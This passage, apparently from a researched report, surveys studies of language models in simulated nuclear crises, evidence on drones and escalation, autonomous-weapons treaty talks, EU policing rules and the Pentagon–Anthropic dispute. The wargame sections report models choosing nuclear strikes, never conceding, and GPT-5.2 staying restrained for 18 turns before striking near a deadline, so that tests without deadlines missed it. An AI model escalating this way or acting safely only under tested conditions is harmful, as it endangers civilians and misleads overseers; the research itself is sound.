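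These percentages fit 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself, so 7% is a single case. In that case, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in a scenario about fear of a first strike. In its two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and a wider but still limited nuclear campaign, and the simulation's random accidents escalated both to all-out war. Such accidents matter far more when the players are already close to all-out war.

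Accidents occurred in 86% of games and complicated the signals between the two sides. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that its opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and that this was an opportunity. Nuclear threats also rarely made opponents back down. The other side de-escalated only 25% of the time after nuclear-level actions, which included threats.

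No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may make conceding hard to learn, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's design may be part of the reason, because every game had a winner and conceding moved a model closer to losing. Because no humans played the same game, it is hard to know how unusual never conceding was.

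GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time (apparently one case in six) and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. In one game with a deadline, it acted with restraint for 18 turns, then launched its nuclear campaign on the 19th, just before the deadline. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it safe. But Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the rest of the scenario.

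The largest test of AI advice produced less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and picked one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The models chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of these answers. Almost all of those were threats, and every model chose using nuclear force less than 2% of the time.

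On the same benchmark, the models' advice was inconsistent. Each model answered each prompt five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24% of these prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Such inconsistency would be a problem even if a model was restrained on average, because an official could keep asking until it recommended what the official already wanted. The advice also depended on which state the model was advising. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States in otherwise identical situations. Some of this difference might reflect the states' real doctrines, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias.

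### Why the results differ so much

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's simulation, in under 2% of its answers on the benchmark, and in at least 93% of runs in a third experiment, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). These rates clearly reflect the set-up as much as the model.

Part of the gap arises because Payne counted games rather than individual answers. A game averaged about 16 turns, and a model could cross the nuclear threshold on any of them. A model with an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28% of 16-turn games. A low rate per answer can therefore produce a high rate per crisis, although 28% is still well below 64% and 86%.

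The options a model is given also affect whether it escalates. Touchent asked nine models for one move in the last round of a board game in which only the model's side had nuclear weapons. Touchent told each model that its leaders expected it to win and that a launch would guarantee victory with no retaliation, and did not mention civilians. Launching was always the winning move, so the experiment measures whether a model will refuse to launch. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition.

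Payne's earlier study, *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (2025), had almost the opposite design. It gave five models a choice between negotiating, matching the other side's force and escalating. Each option had the same expected gain, but negotiating was certain to work while escalating had a 75% chance of achieving nothing. Across three scenarios in English, the models chose to escalate once in over 700 decisions. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games in the later simulation. In the 2025 study, a model could show firmness more moderately by matching the other side's force, and the crisis ended after one decision, before the other side could respond.

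Framing also changed the results within that study. In a border dispute, the models matched the other side's force about 75% of the time when the scenario described a possible loss, and about a third of the time when it described a possible gain. In Payne's sports scenario, which had the same odds, the models chose an all-out attack 86% of the time when their team was 15 points behind with two minutes left, compared with 1% when the game was tied. GPT-5.2 also turned to nuclear weapons when it was losing and time was running out, so the deadline effect in the later simulation is probably real, though neither study isolates it.

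The language of the prompt can also affect whether a model launches. In Touchent's scenario where the model's side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in, it launched in 93% of runs with English reasoning and 37% with Japanese. The Japanese reasoning more often mentioned moral costs and the deaths of millions. But changing the language had no effect on the models that launched almost every time in English.

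The estimates officials supply would also influence the advice. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, asked GPT-4o-mini to rate its willingness to order an invasion from 0 to 100. High domestic support raised the score by about 26 points and good odds of victory by about 23. Heavy civilian deaths lowered it by less than any other drawback did. A military staff that exaggerates its chances would therefore tend to get more warlike advice.

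The way a model is set up can also make it more restrained. Elbaum and Panter reran part of Rivera and colleagues' wargame with one small model, Mistral-7B. Making its output less random cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking it to list ideas for de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%, and it took no nuclear actions in ten runs. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. That seems too strong for a test of one small model, especially as the wargame did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. If a short instruction can make a model more cautious, an official who wants aggressive advice can probably get it just as easily.

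Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages do not describe what leaders might use today. Several generations of models were sensitive to the set-up, and newer ones may well be too, but researchers would have to repeat the tests to find out. None of these experiments measures whether people act on the recommendations, so researchers would also have to show the advice to officials.

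### The case that machines calm conflicts

A leader who hears that missiles are on the way may have only minutes to decide whether to fire back. Although Scharre worries about speed, he thinks AI could help by processing the warning faster and more reliably, leaving the leader more time to think. Surveillance drones might also prevent crises by showing each side what the other is preparing. But a state that can find its rival's hidden missiles can also destroy them, so very good surveillance may make the rival more nervous.

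Using machines might also limit escalation, because a state has no deaths to avenge when it loses one. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) describes two incidents in 2015 that come close to a natural experiment. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

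In June 2019 Iran shot down a $130 million American Global Hawk drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that this did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. President Trump made a similar point at the time, saying "We had nobody in the drone." But the restraint was fairly fragile, since Trump had planned to strike Iranian targets and, by his account, called off the attack ten minutes beforehand. He said that killing about 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

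Lin-Greenberg ran a wargame in which teams of national security professionals responded to the loss of a US military aircraft. Teams were randomly told that the aircraft was either a drone or crewed. Every team that lost a crewed aircraft proposed retaliatory strikes, and none of the teams that lost a drone did, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. He ran the wargame only a few times, but a survey experiment with military officers supported the result. This is better evidence than any available for a flash war, because it includes real shootdowns and a controlled comparison with experienced participants.

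In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drones make conflicts more frequent, because leaders are more willing to send an aircraft when no crew is at risk, but also less likely to grow. His wargames start after the aircraft has been shot down, so they measure only what happens next and do not show that drones make war less likely overall. The restraint he describes also applies to the side that loses a drone, not to people whom a drone has attacked. After a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

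In all these cases, a person decided how to respond and cared whether anyone had been on board. An automated system would be as restrained only if its designers had programmed it to treat the loss of a drone differently from the loss of a crewed aircraft, and if it could identify in time which kind had been lost.

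## Attempts to limit state use of AI in weapons and policing

Designers will reliably build such restraint into weapons only if someone requires it. Since 2014 governments have met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss whether a treaty should require it. The CCW, agreed in 1980, has protocols that each ban or restrict one type of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

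### The Red Cross proposal and its rivals

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the Geneva Conventions, asked states to adopt a treaty with these rules:

1. A ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain.
2. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people.
3. Restrictions on all other autonomous weapons. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or incoming missiles, within limits of time and area and away from civilians, and a person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off.

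Under these rules, a ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles would remain legal, but a quadcopter that searches a town for fighters would not. The ICRC treats people differently from tanks partly because a tank is nearly always a lawful target, while a fighter who surrenders or is badly wounded is no longer one, and software may not detect the surrender or injury.

ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds also argues in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that letting an algorithm decide who lives is morally wrong, however good the technology becomes. She adds that commanders must stay accountable, because nobody can hold a machine to account. But a court would struggle to convict a commander of a war crime that the commander neither intended nor could have predicted.

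Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on one in October 2026. The best argument for acting soon is that these weapons will spread. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build some of them, unlike nuclear weapons. States also find it easier to give up a weapon before their armies depend on it, as when they banned blinding lasers in 1995.

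The United States and Russia prefer voluntary guidelines to a new treaty. International humanitarian law already requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, whatever weapon they use, so a weapon that makes this impossible is illegal. A new ban might outlaw a weapon that turned out to spare civilians, and governments can revise guidelines more easily than a treaty as the technology changes. These are good arguments against banning all autonomy in weapons. But existing law does not specify how much human control an attack needs, so two armies with very different practices can both claim to comply.

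Britain, France and Germany have favoured negotiating the rules first and leaving their legal form open. A government that would refuse to discuss a treaty might accept one after helping to write it, and rules that the main military powers follow could protect more people than stricter rules they ignore. But a government opposed to any limits can take part for years without committing to anything.

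### Definitions, verification and the fear of disarming alone

Lavender, Maven and Ukraine's self-guiding drones are not autonomous weapons under the usual definition, because a person still selects or approves each target. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would therefore not cover the best-documented cases of AI in large-scale killing. Negotiators could instead require real human control over every attack. That would cover targeting support systems, but the main powers would be even less likely to agree because armies already rely on these systems.

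Limits on autonomous weapons are hard to verify because the autonomy is in the software. Inspectors can count missile silos, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether they wait for a pilot's approval before attacking, and their owner could change that with an update after the inspectors leave. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it.

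A state that cannot check on its rival may fear disarming alone. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, restraint while its rival secretly arms costs it 20, and arming is worth 0 whatever the rival does. If $p$ is the probability that the rival complies, restraint is the better choice only when

$$10p - 20(1-p) > 0$$

which means that $p$ must be above two-thirds. Inspections can raise $p$. If the state could also gain 15 by arming against a rival that had disarmed, no amount of trust would be enough, and it would comply only if it expected to be caught and punished. The numbers are invented, but the fear is real. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states recently left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia, which had never joined it.

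### The CCW conference of November 2026

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling on the CCW to begin negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Løvold's newsletter comes from Lex International, a group that campaigns for legal rules on these weapons.

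The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, ending in a draft protocol. On the first day Russia delayed proceedings by objecting to the agenda, NPR reports, and the United States then proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines.

The talks were closed to the public, and the most detailed account of the drafting is from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The main versions were:

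| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", which nobody could quite explain |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" by consensus | An instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

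Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. It would have lost a majority vote heavily, but the talks required consensus, so its continued refusal left the other states to choose between a weaker text and none. The states announced the result at 4:30 a.m. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they now have until 2028 to work out a possible accord and have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

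Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it a watered-down delay. The change of verb may matter less than the campaigners suggest. In 2019, at Russia's suggestion, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which led to a binding treaty. But that committee's mandate named a convention, while the CCW's refers only to an instrument. The United States and Russia can also block whatever the experts produce in 2028.

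Løvold concludes that states which want a treaty should now pursue it outside the CCW. Governments frustrated with the CCW have done this before, negotiating the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions among themselves. The usual objection is that such a treaty would bind few of the states that matter. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined the mine ban.

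Supporters reply that a treaty can make a weapon disreputable even among states that haven't joined it. In 2014 the United States, which had not joined the ban on anti-personnel mines, said it would no longer use them outside the Korean peninsula. It reversed that policy in 2020, so the treaty's effect was real but fragile. The effect might also be weaker for autonomous weapons, which are probably more useful to a major army than mines.

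### Police use falls outside these talks

Even a strong CCW protocol would not cover most policing. The CCW applies to civil wars as well as wars between states, but its text excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Police use of AI therefore falls under human-rights law and national law. Human-rights law allows police to kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life, a much stricter standard than the law of war sets for attacks on enemy fighters. Human-rights law also protects privacy, but enforcement is weak, and China has signed but not ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights.

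The European Union's AI Act sets some of the most detailed limits. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to:

- search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- find suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery.

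A country must pass a law allowing these uses before its police can begin them. A court or independent authority must also approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start at once and request approval within 24 hours, but must stop and delete the data if the court or authority refuses. The Act also bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits.

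These rules would make a general watchlist search on every street illegal, but they still allow a lot of surveillance. The ban covers live identification, so police can run recorded footage through the software later, under looser conditions. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament restricted Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned ones. Critics said this broke the Act, but whether it did depended partly on how quickly the police matched the faces.

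The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A police force needs a judge's approval for a live search, but the Act does not require an intelligence agency to get that approval when it runs the same software for national security. The countries most likely to use AI for repression are outside the EU or have governments that can write exceptions for themselves.

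### Pledges and national rules

The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the same principle in November 2024. The promise is easy to make, since few leaders want to hand that decision to a machine, and it does not stop them from consulting an AI model before they decide.

The United States and China may since have gone further. After President Trump met Xi in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported that month. No written statement released after the talks records the agreement, so it is unclear what "involved" means or whether China understood the agreement the same way.

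The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or say what level is appropriate. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, but operator-supervised systems that defend a ship or base against sudden attacks are exempt. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. The department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

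The directive requires realistic testing, but no method can yet verify how a model will behave in untested situations. If a weapon makes no wrongful attacks in 3,000 trials, its makers can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000. That holds only for situations like those in the trials, and an enemy will try to create different ones. Even an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean, on average, one wrongful attack a day for an army making 1,000 attacks a day. The trials also provide little evidence about the next version of the software. In Payne's wargame, GPT-5.2 seemed fairly restrained until it faced a deadline, and engineers cannot yet find every such condition by examining a model's inner workings.

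### When a developer refuses

Critch and Russell write that refusing to work on AI weapons may seem to be the only contribution computer scientists can make. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. Other companies took over the work, and Palantir now builds Maven. In 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

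The largest test of such limits so far is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Only the contract imposed these limits, because Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor enforce the terms technically.

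In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, its AI model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law was not written for AI-enabled surveillance. For example, the government can legally buy records of people's movements from data brokers, and AI could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people.

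On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without restrictions or to label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on government systems. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

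The government's best argument is that elected authorities should decide how a country fights. Anthropic is unelected, and a company that opposes autonomous weapons today could later refuse to help defend an ally. CGTN (2026) reported that the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said military control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses leaves the military unsure what will work. The Pentagon also denied wanting the uses in question. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reported that its spokesman said mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the Pentagon did not want weapons operating without human involvement.

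This is a strong case for letting the Pentagon choose another supplier, which Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it do, but a weaker case for punishing the company. If the law already forbids both uses, the contract terms would have added few restrictions on the Pentagon. If the law does not forbid them, "all lawful uses" permits what Anthropic feared. Directive 3000.09 does allow autonomous weapons after review.

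The courts have split over the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down and make an operation fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her as writing that the law does not count a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions"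 as such a risk.

Both rulings can stand at once because Hegseth used two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. On 13 October the company asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

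The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, according to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a South Korean summary of BBC reporting. This was about two months later than planned because several systems depended on the model. The Pentagon had also expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. In February, Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon and brought its contract terms into public view, but there is no sign that it ruled out either use.

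One company's refusal can block a use only if no adequate substitute exists. If four suppliers each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, all four would refuse about 6% of the time. At 90% each, all four would refuse about 66% of the time. In practice companies watch one another, so one refusal could encourage others, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Punishment can discourage refusals. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and it argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes other American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports.
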